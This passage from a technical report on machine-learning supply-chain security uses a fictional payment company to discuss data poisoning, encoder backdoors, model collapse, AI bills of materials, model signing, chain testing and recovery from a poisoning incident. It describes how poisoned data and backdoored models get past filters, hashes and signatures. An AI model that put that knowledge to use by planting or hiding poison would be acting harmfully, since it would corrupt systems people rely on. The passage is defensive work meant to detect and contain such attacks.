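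Rewriting the data with a language model also gives mixed results. Graf and colleagues found that it removed crude poison, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. A good paraphrase preserves a text's claims, including the attacker's.

A company that builds on somebody else's model should put its own vetted data in the last stage of training, where that data has the most influence. This may weaken an inherited bias, but the company still has to test for backdoors separately.

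### Model collapse

Training on model-written data can also do damage without an attacker. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define model collapse as the decline of generative models, which produce text, images or other data, as each generation trains on more of what earlier models produced. If $D_0$ is the original human data, $p_t$ the output of the model in generation $t$ and $\lambda_t$ the synthetic share, the next model learns from the mixture

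$$D_t = (1-\lambda_t)\, D_0 + \lambda_t \, p_t.$$

A small example shows why quality declines. Suppose a model learns from 100 order descriptions, two of which are for antique instruments. It learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new descriptions for the next model to learn from. There is a $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, chance that none is for an antique instrument, in which case the next model cannot write one either. With no new human data, antique instruments have about an even chance of disappearing by the fifth generation, while common orders, such as those for shoes, will still be common. Eventually, only one kind of order will be left.

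Real models add errors because they cannot represent the data exactly and training does not find the best possible fit. Settings that make a model choose its most likely words more often speed up the loss of unusual text by keeping it out of the next training set.

Fresh human data slows or prevents this, because it brings lost cases back. In the example, if half of every new training set came from real customers, antique instruments could vanish from one generation and return in the next. It is unclear how much real data is enough. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but also that synthetic data is safe below a limit that depends on the task. Both can be true only if the limit is very low for some tasks. They also describe collapse as generally irreversible. That applies when a model's successors learn only from its output, but a company that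 has kept its original human data can train a new model from it.

Collapse and poisoning need different tests. Collapse affects rare material of every kind, so a team can watch for it by counting distinct phrases or measuring accuracy on unusual cases. Poison may affect only one subject or trigger and leave both measures unchanged. Adding human data is a good remedy for collapse and would also dilute poison of the Phantom Transfer kind, whose strength depends on its share of the training set. But more human data may not help against a backdoor planted in pretraining, because earlier work cited by Graf and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one, regardless of the training set's size.

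## Documenting models, features and their dependencies

When a company learns that an encoder has a backdoor or that last week's feature data was wrong, it has to find every model the problem may have affected. Its records should show what feeds each model, who uses its output, which versions trained on suspect data, and whom the owner must tell before changing anything.

The first two questions are about the same connections, seen from opposite ends. Let $I(w)$ be the list of everything that model $w$ reads. The consumers of a model $v$ are then

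$$C(v) = \{\, w : v \in I(w) \,\}.$$

A company can therefore find out who uses a score by collecting every model's list of inputs, but only if every consumer has a list and all the lists identify the score in the same way. At the payment company, the credit-limit team never wrote a list, so its use of the risk score stays hidden no matter how carefully the payments team documents its own model.

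A model version's training date is not enough to show whether it trained on suspect data. Suppose the device scores were wrong from 3 to 5 March. Payments are labelled "legitimate" only after 60 days, so most payments from those days enter the training set between 2 and 4 May. Versions of the payment-risk model trained from early May onwards therefore use far more of the faulty data than the three versions that a search for training dates of 3 to 5 March would find. The company needs a record of which payments each version trained on, such as the identifier of a saved copy of the training set.

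### The G7's bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. If somebody finds a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search its SBOMs for that component instead of inspecting every product. An SBOM for AI also lists models and datasets and describes how they are related.

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published 50 minimum elements for such a list, grouped into seven clusters. They supplement the elements of an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote them with the European Commission. The elements are voluntary, and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

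| Cluster | Elements | What it records | Example at the payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM's own author, version, date and signature, and dependency relationships | The payments team generated the list this morning |
| System level properties | 9 | Components, data flow and area of use | Device scores and embeddings flow into the payment-risk model |
| Models | 13 | Version, producer, lineage, hash, training methods and licence | The installed version of the vendor's encoder |
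| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, labelling, statistics and sensitivity | Some "fraud" labels come from the model's own blocks |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | The library that runs the encoder |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certificates and where to look up known flaws | A filter on incoming order text |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security measurements and operating performance | Response time at peak load |

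The element for dependency relationships covers cases where one component includes another or derives largely from it. The encoder fits easily because the company's system includes it. The device score fits less well because the payment-risk model only reads it from the device-reputation model, which another team runs and retrains. The dataset cluster has its own dependency element for the software and earlier datasets used to produce a dataset. That software includes labelling tools, so the payments team could list its own model as one.

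A live score is easier to record under system data flow, the element that describes how data moves from source to destination, including calls to outside services and messages between agents. The entry can be a link or free text, so a program may not be able to search it. No element specifically covers a dependency in which a score decides where a case goes next. The closest is a link to documentation on how the system's inputs and outputs affect its decisions.

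The model description includes lineage, meaning the earlier models that the producer fine-tuned or distilled and any "known derivative models". The payment company could use this entry to check whether its encoder descends from a model with a reported backdoor. The dataset cluster also covers how the producer created any synthetic data, but does not explicitly cover which model generated it. For poison such as Phantom Transfer, which survived every filter on the data, the name of the teacher model may be the most useful fact in the record.

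A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. The G7 elements include hashes for model files and datasets. By comparing hashes, the payment company can confirm that the encoder it runs is the file the vendor published. But a matching hash does not reveal changes made to data before publication, as agencies from eight countries note in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, supply-chain guidance from March 2026. The same is true of models, so an encoder that the vendor published with a backdoor would still pass the check. A hash also doesn't cover a model's inputs. When the device team recalibrated its score, the payment-risk model's decisions changed but its file, and therefore its hash, did not.

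### Whether the list would reveal the credit-limit team

An SBOM for the payment-risk system would probably not mention the credit-limit team, because it lists components and the credit-limit model is not a component of anything the payments team builds. The only element that explicitly covers anything downstream is the one for known derivative models. The credit-limit model reads the risk score but doesn't reuse the payment-risk model's weights, so it is not a derivative in that sense. Even if it were, the payments team couldn't list it because they don't know about it.

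An SBOM for the credit-limit system could reveal the connection. A careful author would list the risk score under data flow and the payment log under dataset provenance. Somebody would then have to search the company's SBOMs for the risk score, and the search would fail if the author had written only "internal payment data" instead of a recognisable identifier.

The company could also treat all its models as one system and write a single SBOM for it. The data flow would then have to include the credit-limit model, but whoever wrote the SBOM would first have to discover the connection by other means.

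A general SBOM may also leave out faulty feature data. The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from other countries, allows SBOM authors to exclude files that are not code, though they may include security-relevant ones such as configurations. An SBOM that meets the minimum could therefore omit the feature file that brought down Cloudflare's network in 2025.

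### Model cards, datasheets, registries and lineage

Companies also keep several other kinds of record that contain some of the same information. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, training, performance and limitations. A datasheet does the same for a dataset, including how its creators collected and labelled the data. A feature-store registry holds the definition and source of each feature. Lineage software records what each data job reads and writes as it runs.

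| Record | What it shows upstream | What it shows downstream | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Training data, and often the base model | Intended uses, but seldom the actual users | The model's developers |
| Datasheet | Sources, collection and labelling | Suitable uses and some known ones | The dataset's creators |
| Feature-store registry | The definition and source of a feature | Models that declare which features they read | The team that publishes the feature |
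| Automatic lineage | Tables and files that a job read | Later jobs that read its output | Software |
| SBOM for AI | Components, datasets and data flow | Known derivative models | A tool or the system's producer |

A model card might have helped the credit-limit team more than the payments team. It would have explained that the risk score estimates the chance of fraud, not the chance that a customer will fail to repay. But the payments team could not have learned from the card whether anyone had read it. CISA mentions model cards as a possible addition to an SBOM, and the G7 elements allow an author to link to one instead of repeating its contents.

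Of the records in the table, automatic lineage is the most likely to reveal the credit-limit team, because it does not rely on anyone's willingness to report. The software would record that a credit-limit job reads the payment log every night. This record is more useful if it tracks individual columns. Suppose 40 jobs read the log but only three use the column with the risk score. Column-level lineage would list only those three, whereas table-level lineage would list all 40, and somebody would have to question the owners of the other 37 jobs unnecessarily.

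Lineage software cannot track data outside the systems it monitors. If an analyst exports the log to a spreadsheet and another team builds a model from it, the lineage record ends at the export. Methods that would show every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development, according to the eight-country guidance. Lineage records also don't include what a value means. They can show that a job reads the device score, but not that 0.8 used to mean something different.

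### A register of consumers

The payments team's most important record is a register of everyone who uses its risk score. The team can build the register from declared uses and check it against the access logs. If the logs show that 14 systems read the score in three months and the register lists 11 of them, it covers 79% of the known readers. The true coverage may be lower, because the logs do not show systems that read a copy of the score and may miss a job that runs once a year. The team can still start by following up on the three unlisted systems.

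The register also has to include rules. The credit-limit system's threshold of 0.9 is a single line of code that nobody would think of as a model, yet it caused the problem when the device team recalibrated its score.

To give notice of a change, each team needs to know only its direct consumers. When the device team changes its score, it tells its consumers, including the payments team. The payments team tests whether the new score changes its own output and, if so, tells its consumers, including the credit-limit team. If a consumer is missing from a team's records, the notice doesn't reach that consumer or anyone further down the chain. A team that tests only its average accuracy may also miss a change in its output and not notify its consumers.

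### Present duties

The eight-country guidance advises organisations to "require and maintain" bills of materials for AI and for software, or equivalent documentation. It also recommends identifying suppliers and subcontractors, and writing security requirements and shared responsibilities into contracts. For the payment company, that would mean asking the encoder's vendor for a software bill of materials before installing an update. The guidance is advisory and concentrates on what an organisation buys. It gives little attention to internal dependencies, such as a score that one team takes from another team's log.

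Bank supervisors have dealt for longer with models that depend on other models. In the United States, their main guidance was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. It described it as useful for a bank's model inventory to list each model's outputs and their intended use, along with its inputs and underlying components, which might include other models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026.

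The new guidance advises banks to assess risk across all their models, including risk from "interactions and dependencies among models" and from reliance on the same data or methods. Inventories should contain enough information to understand risk both for single models and in aggregate, but the guidance no longer suggests particular entries. A bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis of the new use and review its controls, neither of which happened when the risk score began to influence credit limits.

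The guidance does not bind banks. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and leaves out generative and agentic AI. Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank's model inventory could therefore be complete under this definition and still omit a rule like the one at 0.9.

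As part of the same reform, the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Its announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance leaves out.

The European Union's AI Act creates binding duties, but the relevant ones apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk and have not yet taken effect. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

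Three of the Act's articles matter most for dependencies:

- Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows how a system meets the rules. Its contents, listed in Annex IV, include the system's interaction with other AI systems and the origin and labelling of its training data. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
- Article 15 deals with feedback loops, poisoning and faults that arise from interaction with other systems.
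- Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its outside suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Breaches can lead to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

Probably only one of the payment company's two models would be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count an increase in a credit card limit as an essential service, except for premium cards. A model that assesses customers' creditworthiness for such an increase would therefore be high-risk. A system intended mainly to detect fraud would not be, even if its output may feed a creditworthiness assessment.

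The credit-limit team would then have to document a system that depends on the risk score, but the team that owns the score would have no such duty. Article 25 would not help, because both teams belong to the same company and neither is an outside supplier. The encoder does come from an outside vendor, but the credit-limit model depends on it only through the risk score. Whether the vendor would need an agreement depends on where one AI system ends and the next begins, which the draft leaves to a case-by-case assessment.

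Feedback loops raise a similar problem. The AI Act's *Article 15* requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, but only in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. In the payment company's loop between credit limits and risk scores, part of the learning happens in a system outside the high-risk category. It is unclear whether the duty would cover the loop if the credit-limit model were never retrained.

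Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. This covers both a poisoned log and an encoder with a backdoor. A provider can hardly respond to a compromised component without knowing which of its systems contain it, so the article creates a practical need for lineage records even though it doesn't mention them.

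CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an ordinary SBOM in their technical documentation. This requirement is more likely to apply to a vendor that sells an encoder as software than to a team that shares a score with colleagues.

### A completed record for one dependency

None of these documents includes a form that would have prevented the credit-limit failure, but the record below would have come close. It describes the credit-limit system's use of the risk score, and is written as if the payments team had discovered this use and both teams had agreed on terms.

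| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Payments team, with a contact who is always on call |
| Consumers | Payment decisions; the review queue; the credit-limit model; the rule that blocks limit increases above 0.9 |
| Version | A new model each day; the log stores the version with every score |
| Meaning and range | Estimated probability that a payment is fraudulent, from 0 to 1; not a measure of ability to repay |
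| Inputs from other models | Device score and order-text embedding, each with its version |
| Freshness | Calculated at each payment; the credit-limit system reads the log nightly, and its rule looks back one month |
| Training sources | Logged payments, with labels from chargebacks, from 60 days without a dispute and from the model's own blocks |
| Fallback | If scores are missing or faulty, leave credit limits unchanged |
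| Notice period | One month before a change in meaning or scale, or before any release that would move the number of accounts above 0.9 by more than 10%; immediate notice of a fault |
| Last confirmed | 1 December 2026, by both teams |

The notice period is based on how the consumer uses the score. The rule looks back one month, so the credit-limit team needs a month of old and new scores side by side to choose a new threshold from complete data. In the recalibration example, the number of accounts scoring above 0.9 fell by 40%, four times the limit in the record, so the payments team would have had to warn the credit-limit team.

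If thieves find a weakness in the fraud model, the payments team cannot wait a month to release a better one. It could use the new score for payments immediately and keep supplying the old one to the credit-limit team until the month is over, with the usual drawbacks of a pinned version.

Credit limits also need a different fallback from payments. A payment needs an answer within seconds, so the company has to approve, block or review it. A credit limit can usually stay unchanged for a few days, and waiting for an increase does a customer little harm. One score can therefore need a separate fallback for each system that uses it, and a general model card is unlikely to include them.

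Software can fill in the version, the training data, the inputs and most of the consumers, but people have to write down the meaning, the fallback and the notice period, because these are agreements between teams and aren't recorded in any log.

### Records that go stale

Critics usually object that such records soon go out of date. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every release. The device team retrains every hour and the payments team every day, so together they produce 25 new model versions a day, or more than 9,000 a year. CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm the producer and the recipient. It suggests that recipients could instead fetch a snapshot through an API.

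Most of the record does not change every hour, however. Today's 24 device-reputation models have the same owner, consumers and fallback. The training software can write a short record for each version, with its hash and the identifier of its training data, and link it to a longer one that people maintain. The longer record still goes out of date. If each of 40 dependencies has a 2% chance of changing in any month and nobody updates their records, about nine of the 40 records will be wrong after a year.

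An incorrect record can do more harm than a missing one. CISA wants component lists to be complete enough that a company can rule out a newly reported flaw if the affected component is not listed. If the list is stale and omits a component the company uses, the company would wrongly rule out the flaw. CISA therefore recommends marking missing information as either unknown or deliberately withheld, so that readers can see where the record is incomplete. The "last confirmed" date in the payment company's record has a similar purpose. If nobody has confirmed an entry for six months, readers should check it before relying on it. A digital signature shows who made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was accurate.

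### Records that help attackers

The records can also help an attacker. Someone who steals them learns which encoder the company uses, and so which one to license and study. A list of fallbacks shows what happens when a score is missing, and a list of thresholds shows how far a score has to fall. A map of how the models are connected would help with an overload attack such as AESOP.

These dangers would remain even if the company kept no records, because the vendor may name it as a customer and a patient thief can find a threshold by trial and error. The company's own engineers would also have to reconstruct the dependency map during an incident. A better approach is to keep records but give each reader only the parts they need. The vendor's customers need the encoder's version, hash, lineage and known flaws, while the payment company's thresholds, fallbacks and list of consumers can stay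 with the teams involved.

CISA takes a similar position on SBOMs in general. Producers may use access controls to keep SBOM data from unauthorised people, but these should not stop authorised recipients from sharing it with each other or loading it into their security tools. A producer may withhold details if it says so and gives recipients a way to ask about them. Recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential information is missing, and take that into account when they choose a supplier.

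An intruder already inside the company's network could use the register to find the feature that reaches the most models. If the intruder could also edit the register, deleting one line would keep a poisoned model out of the search for affected systems. The company should protect the register as carefully as the models it describes, and regularly compare it with access logs that people who can edit the register cannot change.

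## Controlling access, testing the whole chain and recovering from compromise

A register of consumers shows who has permission to use a score, but it does not stop anybody else from reading it. Access rules can do that. They can also ensure that no single account, whether it belongs to a person or a program, controls every step from raw data to live decisions. The payment company could divide the rights like this:

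| Account | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Device-score pipeline | Write device scores | Write other features, or change what a feature means |
| Live payment service | Read current features and add entries to the log | Write features or edit old log entries |
| Training job | Read past features and add a new model to the registry | Put that model into live use |
| Release service | Put a tested model into live use | Create or alter a model |
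| Engineer | Propose a feature definition | Publish it without a colleague's approval |

If access rights are divided, an intruder who takes over the training job could add a harmful model to the registry, but the release service would still have to accept it. In the demonstration network that Bitton and colleagues analysed, a public web server could reach the feature store, although a web server has no reason to write features. Dividing rights does not stop an attacker from misusing the rights that a compromised account needs for its work. Whoever controls the device-score pipeline, for example, can still write false device scores.

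The credit-limit team became an undeclared consumer because the risk score sat in a log that the team could already read. The payments team could move the score to a separate table and give each consuming system its own credentials, which work only while that system has a current entry in the register. With this arrangement, the credit-limit job would have failed on its first attempt, and its engineers would have had to ask for access. Suddenly blocking systems that already depend on a score could cause an outage, so the owners should complete the register from the access logs before they refuse unregistered systems. Approval also has to be quick, or engineers will look for a way around it. A registered consumer can still copy the score into its own tables, where others may find it.

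Training data and live data need separate protection too. Bitton and colleagues consider it an advantage that a feature store supplies the same values to experiments, training and the live service, because this avoids training–serving skew. A company can keep that advantage while using different credentials for the live and training databases and letting data flow only from live to training. This prevents someone who breaks into the live database from rewriting past records, and an analyst with access to past records from changing current decisions.

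False values still reach the payment log, because the live service logs whatever it reads. To detect scores that were changed on the way, the device team can keep its own record of every score it issues, and a nightly job can compare that record with the log. The comparison will not catch a false score that the device-reputation model produced itself, because both records will contain it.

### What a signature shows

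Access rules protect a file only inside the company's own systems. A digital signature lets a recipient check who issued a file and whether anybody has changed it since. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the procedure for models:

1. The producer calculates a hash of each file that belongs to the model.
2. The producer lists the hashes in a manifest, puts the manifest into a standard form and signs it with a private key.
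3. The user checks that the signer is somebody the company's policy trusts.
4. The user checks the signature with the signer's public key or certificate, which shows that nobody has altered the manifest.
5. The user recalculates the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. If any hash differs, the check fails.

An insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so CoSAI recommends signing it as early as possible and again at publication. Users should verify a model when they download it and again just before they load it into memory.

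A thief who steals a long-lived private key can sign anything with it, so the signing project Sigstore uses certificates that expire quickly instead. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models, partly because it prevents "split-view attacks", in which users are given different versions of a model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format in which one signature can cover weights, configuration files and datasets together. Arif, Lou and Zheng found in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) that companies protect the wrappers and configuration files around a model less well than its weights. Signing the whole bundle closes that gap.

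A valid signature, like a matching hash, does not show that a model was clean to begin with. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that checks on the model alone may not detect data poisoning, and *Sentry* (2025) calls for integrity checks at every step of the pipeline. Signatures still help investigators after a poisoning attack. In what CoSAI calls signature chaining, they link each model to the models and data it came from, creating a lineage that nobody can change without detection.

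The payment company produces 25 new model versions a day, so software has to sign them. An intruder on the training server could then get a valid signature for any model, unless a separate machine holds the key and signs only after running its own checks.

The developer's signature also stops applying when somebody converts the model. Many people run quantised copies of language models, which store each weight in fewer bits and usually come from somebody other than the developer. Whoever makes the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't show that the copy is free of backdoors. Users can check this directly by repeating the conversion and comparing the two files byte for byte. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in one popular format and found that none recorded enough information for this check.

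The format has no field for the build environment, such as compiler settings, so the result reflects missing records more than technical limits. When Liu and Tsai supplied two details that four repositories had left out, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. A statistical test they studied, which tolerates small differences, failed to detect a targeted edit. If the payment company compresses the vendor's encoder to make it faster, it should therefore record the original file's hash, the conversion settings and the build environment, then sign the compressed file with its own key.

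### Tests that cover the whole chain

Signatures and access rules do not stop a harmful upgrade that everyone has approved, so testing has to catch it, but the two usual kinds of test both have gaps. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) point out in *SETA* that testing each model alone cannot reveal faults that arise when models interact, while testing only the final output shows that a chain has failed but not where.

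For example, the recalibrated device score passed the device team's tests. The payment-risk model would also have passed its own tests if they used stored device scores on the old scale. Neither set of tests included the credit-limit system's threshold of 0.9.

The company could have found the problem by recording a month of payments with their raw inputs and feature values, replaying them through the old and new chains, and comparing every decision, including those of the credit-limit system. Before any customer received more credit, it would have seen that 8,000 accounts would lose their block. Engineers must disconnect the test copy from anything that moves money or sends messages.

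A clean replay can still miss changed decisions. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen payments changes its outcome, the true share of changed decisions could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level, or 60 a day for a company that handles 200,000 payments daily. The sample should therefore include extra payments near the thresholds and from past attacks. Replay also cannot show how people would react to the new version, such as whether a blocked customer would try another card.

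Engineers can use the same recorded payments to prepare for accidents through fault injection. They damage one feature at a time, for example by removing it, freezing it at yesterday's value or changing its unit, then count how many decisions change and note which alarms go off. A feature whose failure changes many decisions without setting off an alarm needs attention first.

These tests do not require correct answers for every case. A team can instead write rules about how outputs should respond, such as that raising only the device score must never lower the risk score. Chowdhury and D'Souza applied rules of this kind to a system for railway vehicles, in which a detector finds objects in camera images and passes some of them to specialised classifiers. They added fog, snow, blur or noise to the images, ran the whole system again and checked each component's output against its output for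 the original image. Each component's score starts from

$$\text{FC}_i = \frac{\text{failed runs in which component } i \text{ broke its rules}}{\text{all failed runs}},$$

which they then divide by the sum over all components. In fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the classifier for main signals 0.10.

The published scores are not reliable as shares of blame. They should add up to 1 but add up to 1.05 for changes in brightness and 0.25 for one type of noise. In a check on three image classifiers, the method estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points but ranked the wrong one last. The true gap between the bottom two was only 0.16 points, so this mistake hardly matters. More seriously, the scores measure correlation, as Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge. A classifier can score badly because the detector sent it a bad image.

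### Monitoring every dependency

Some changes appear only in live use, so a company also has to compare the values on each dependency with those from a reference period. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b},$$

where $p_b$ is the share of scores that fell in band $b$ during the reference period and $q_b$ is the share now. Suppose 80% of device scores were below 0.5, 15% were between 0.5 and 0.75, and 5% were higher. After a recalibration, the shares are 80%, 19% and 1%. The index is

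$$0.04 \ln\frac{0.19}{0.15} + (-0.04)\ln\frac{0.01}{0.05} \approx 0.07.$$

A common rule of thumb treats any value below 0.1 as no significant change, yet four-fifths of the phones in the top band have left that band. The company should therefore also monitor whatever each consumer relies on, such as the share of scores above that consumer's threshold.

Measuring scores at both ends of a dependency helps locate a fault. If the scores look normal when they leave the device-reputation model but not when they reach the payment-risk model, the fault is in the pipeline between them. If they have changed at both ends, the cause may be the model, its data or a real change in customers' behaviour. To separate these causes, the device team can score the same 1,000 stored device records after every update. Because the records stay the same, customers' behaviour cannot explain a change in their scores.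 The payments team can do the same with 1,000 stored order texts and check whether each text still has the same nearest neighbours among the embeddings.

An attacker can avoid such alerts by changing very few values or by moving slowly. A score that falls by 0.5% a day will look stable next to yesterday's, but after 60 days it will have fallen by 26%. Comparing it with the score on a fixed date as well would reveal this. More comparisons mean more false alarms. With 40 dependencies and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each per day, the company will have at least one false alarm on about a third of days.

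### Tracing a wrong decision

After an alert or a complaint, operators still need to find out which component is at fault. The most direct way is to correct one component's output, rerun the rest of the chain and see whether the final result improves. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this with a system that captions photographs. A detector lists the words that fit the picture, a language model writes possible captions from them, and a ranking model picks one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output for 1,000 images and to judge the captions.

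| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking model | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranking model. The study also showed that a correct repair can make the result worse. When workers removed the wrong word "computer" from the list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the language model assigned a low probability to such a bear and generated a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the words for activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. An improvement after a correction shows where a repair would help, but the error may have begun elsewhere because, for example, better ranking can compensate for some earlier mistakes. All the corrections together cost $1,850, which is affordable for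 a periodic check but not for every complaint.

At the payment company, an investigator could take a fraudulent payment that the system approved, substitute the correct device score and rerun the payment-risk model. If the model now blocks the payment, the investigator would next check whether the device-reputation model or its data produced the false score. This only works if the company has logged every intermediate output.

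Chains of language-model agents are harder to analyse because their messages are free text. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a program correctly found the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart, Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. A record of dependencies would show that the answer relied on the program, but the error arose when the next agent misread the program's correct output.

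BLADE therefore examines how each agent used the messages it received. It first estimates which earlier messages each step depends on. For the strongest of these connections, it judges whether the agent used the message correctly, added an error, passed one on or repaired one. Finally, it reviews the whole record and can attribute the failure to any step. A single AI model makes all the judgments, and analysing 1,228 failed runs cost about $1.90 in total.

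Averaged over five sets of failures, BLADE identified the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time. The same AI model, prompted directly without the extra evidence, reached 60.3% and 52.0%. In a follow-up test on four of the sets, tracing dependencies without judging how agents used them improved results on three and made them slightly worse on the fourth. Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of failure. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of one set of planted errors, but in only 31.0% and 54.0% of the two sets of natural ones. Its answer is a good starting point for an investigation, but is too uncertain to justify withdrawing a component automatically.

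If the component at fault is a model, the cause may lie in its training data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces abnormal behaviour back to the responsible training examples, and can do so from a single affected case. Retraining without those examples removed several kinds of poison, and the method outperformed five other detection algorithms in all the scenarios tested.

### A second signal that can fail separately

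During the search for the cause, a second signal can keep a bad one from determining the outcome alone. If two fraud signals each miss 10% of thieves and their failures are independent, only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of thieves get past both.

Now suppose that half of each signal's misses come from a source that they share, so that 5% of thieves get past both at once. Each signal then misses another 5.3% of the remaining thieves by itself, and the share who get past both is

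$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 5.3\%.$$

The second signal now removes about half of the misses instead of nine-tenths. This could happen if the payment company added a model that compares the order text with the customer's earlier purchases but built it on the same vendor's encoder. A trigger phrase might then mislead both models. Two device scores from different vendors can also fail together if both vendors buy data from the same supplier.

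Lineage can reveal such overlaps. If $\text{Anc}(a)$ is everything that signal $a$ came from, two signals have no recorded source in common when

$$\text{Anc}(a) \cap \text{Anc}(b) = \varnothing.$$

An empty result may mean only that a vendor has not disclosed its sources. The company can also corrupt each input in a replay and check whether both signals change.

If two independent signals each wrongly flag 2% of honest customers and either can stop a payment, the company will stop nearly 4% of honest payments. It could instead send cases where the signals disagree to a reviewer, if the review queue has room. A thief can also attack both signals at once, for example by using a clean phone and an old account, so the 1% in the example above applies to accidents better than to attacks.

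### Recovering from three days of poison

Suppose false events enter the payment company's device data on Monday at 09:00 and make a group of thieves' phones look trustworthy. The device team finds the false events on Thursday at 09:00. The device-reputation model retrains at half past every hour and the payment-risk model at 02:00 every night, so 72 versions of the first and three of the second have trained by then.

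The company has to withdraw or recheck everything that a path in its lineage connects to the false events:

| Item | What the poison may have affected | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Device events | Events from the poisoned source since Monday 09:00 | Set them aside and keep a copy as evidence |
| Device-reputation model | 72 versions, from Monday 09:30 to Thursday 08:30 | Go back to Monday 08:30, then retrain |
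| Stored device scores | Scores calculated since Monday 09:00, in both databases | Recalculate |
| Payment-risk model | The versions from Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday | Go back to Monday 02:00, then retrain |
| Risk scores and labels in the payment log | Entries since Monday 09:00 | Mark as suspect, then correct |
| Credit limits | Increases since Monday 09:00 | Recheck |
| Text encoder | Nothing, because no path leads to it | Keep using it |

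The Monday 02:00 version of the payment-risk model is clean, but the scores it produced between Monday 09:00 and Tuesday 02:00 are not, because it was reading false device scores. A search only for poisoned models would miss these payment-risk scores.

Restoring only the device-reputation model would leave much of the damage in place. The latest payment-risk model has trained on frauds with falsely low device scores, so it gives that feature less weight. Suppose it now adds 3.5 times the device score to the log-odds of fraud, instead of 4 times. For a thief's phone with a correct score of 0.80, the log-odds fall by $0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.40$, from 2.44 to 2.04, and the risk falls from 0.92 to 0.88. The company therefore sends the payment to a reviewer instead of blocking it.

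The log would also poison later models. Most of this week's payments have no label yet, so unless somebody marks the suspect entries, they would enter the training set in about two months, long after the incident seemed to be over. The credit-limit rule would go wrong sooner, because it would keep approving increases for up to a month for accounts whose risk scores had been falsely low.

On Thursday morning, the company should first block the source of the false events and pause retraining and credit increases. It can then restore Monday's device-reputation and payment-risk models together. They worked together that morning, so their scales and formats match. These versions were not trained on fraud methods that appeared later in the week, so the company may want to send reviewers more payments than usual. It should also warn every consumer in the register.

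Rebuilding starts with the upstream components and moves downstream, because anything rebuilt before its inputs are clean will have to be rebuilt again. The hours in this table are invented.

| Step | Starts after | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the false device events | – | 6 |
| 2. Train a new device-reputation model | Step 1 | 1 |
| 3. Recalculate three days of past device scores | Step 1 | 3 |
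| 4. Recalculate risk scores and correct the labels | Step 3 | 2 |
| 5. Train a new payment-risk model | Step 4 | 4 |
| 6. Recheck credit limits, and retrain that model if it used the log | Step 4 | 2 |
| 7. Replay recorded payments through the whole chain | Steps 2, 5 and 6 | 2 |

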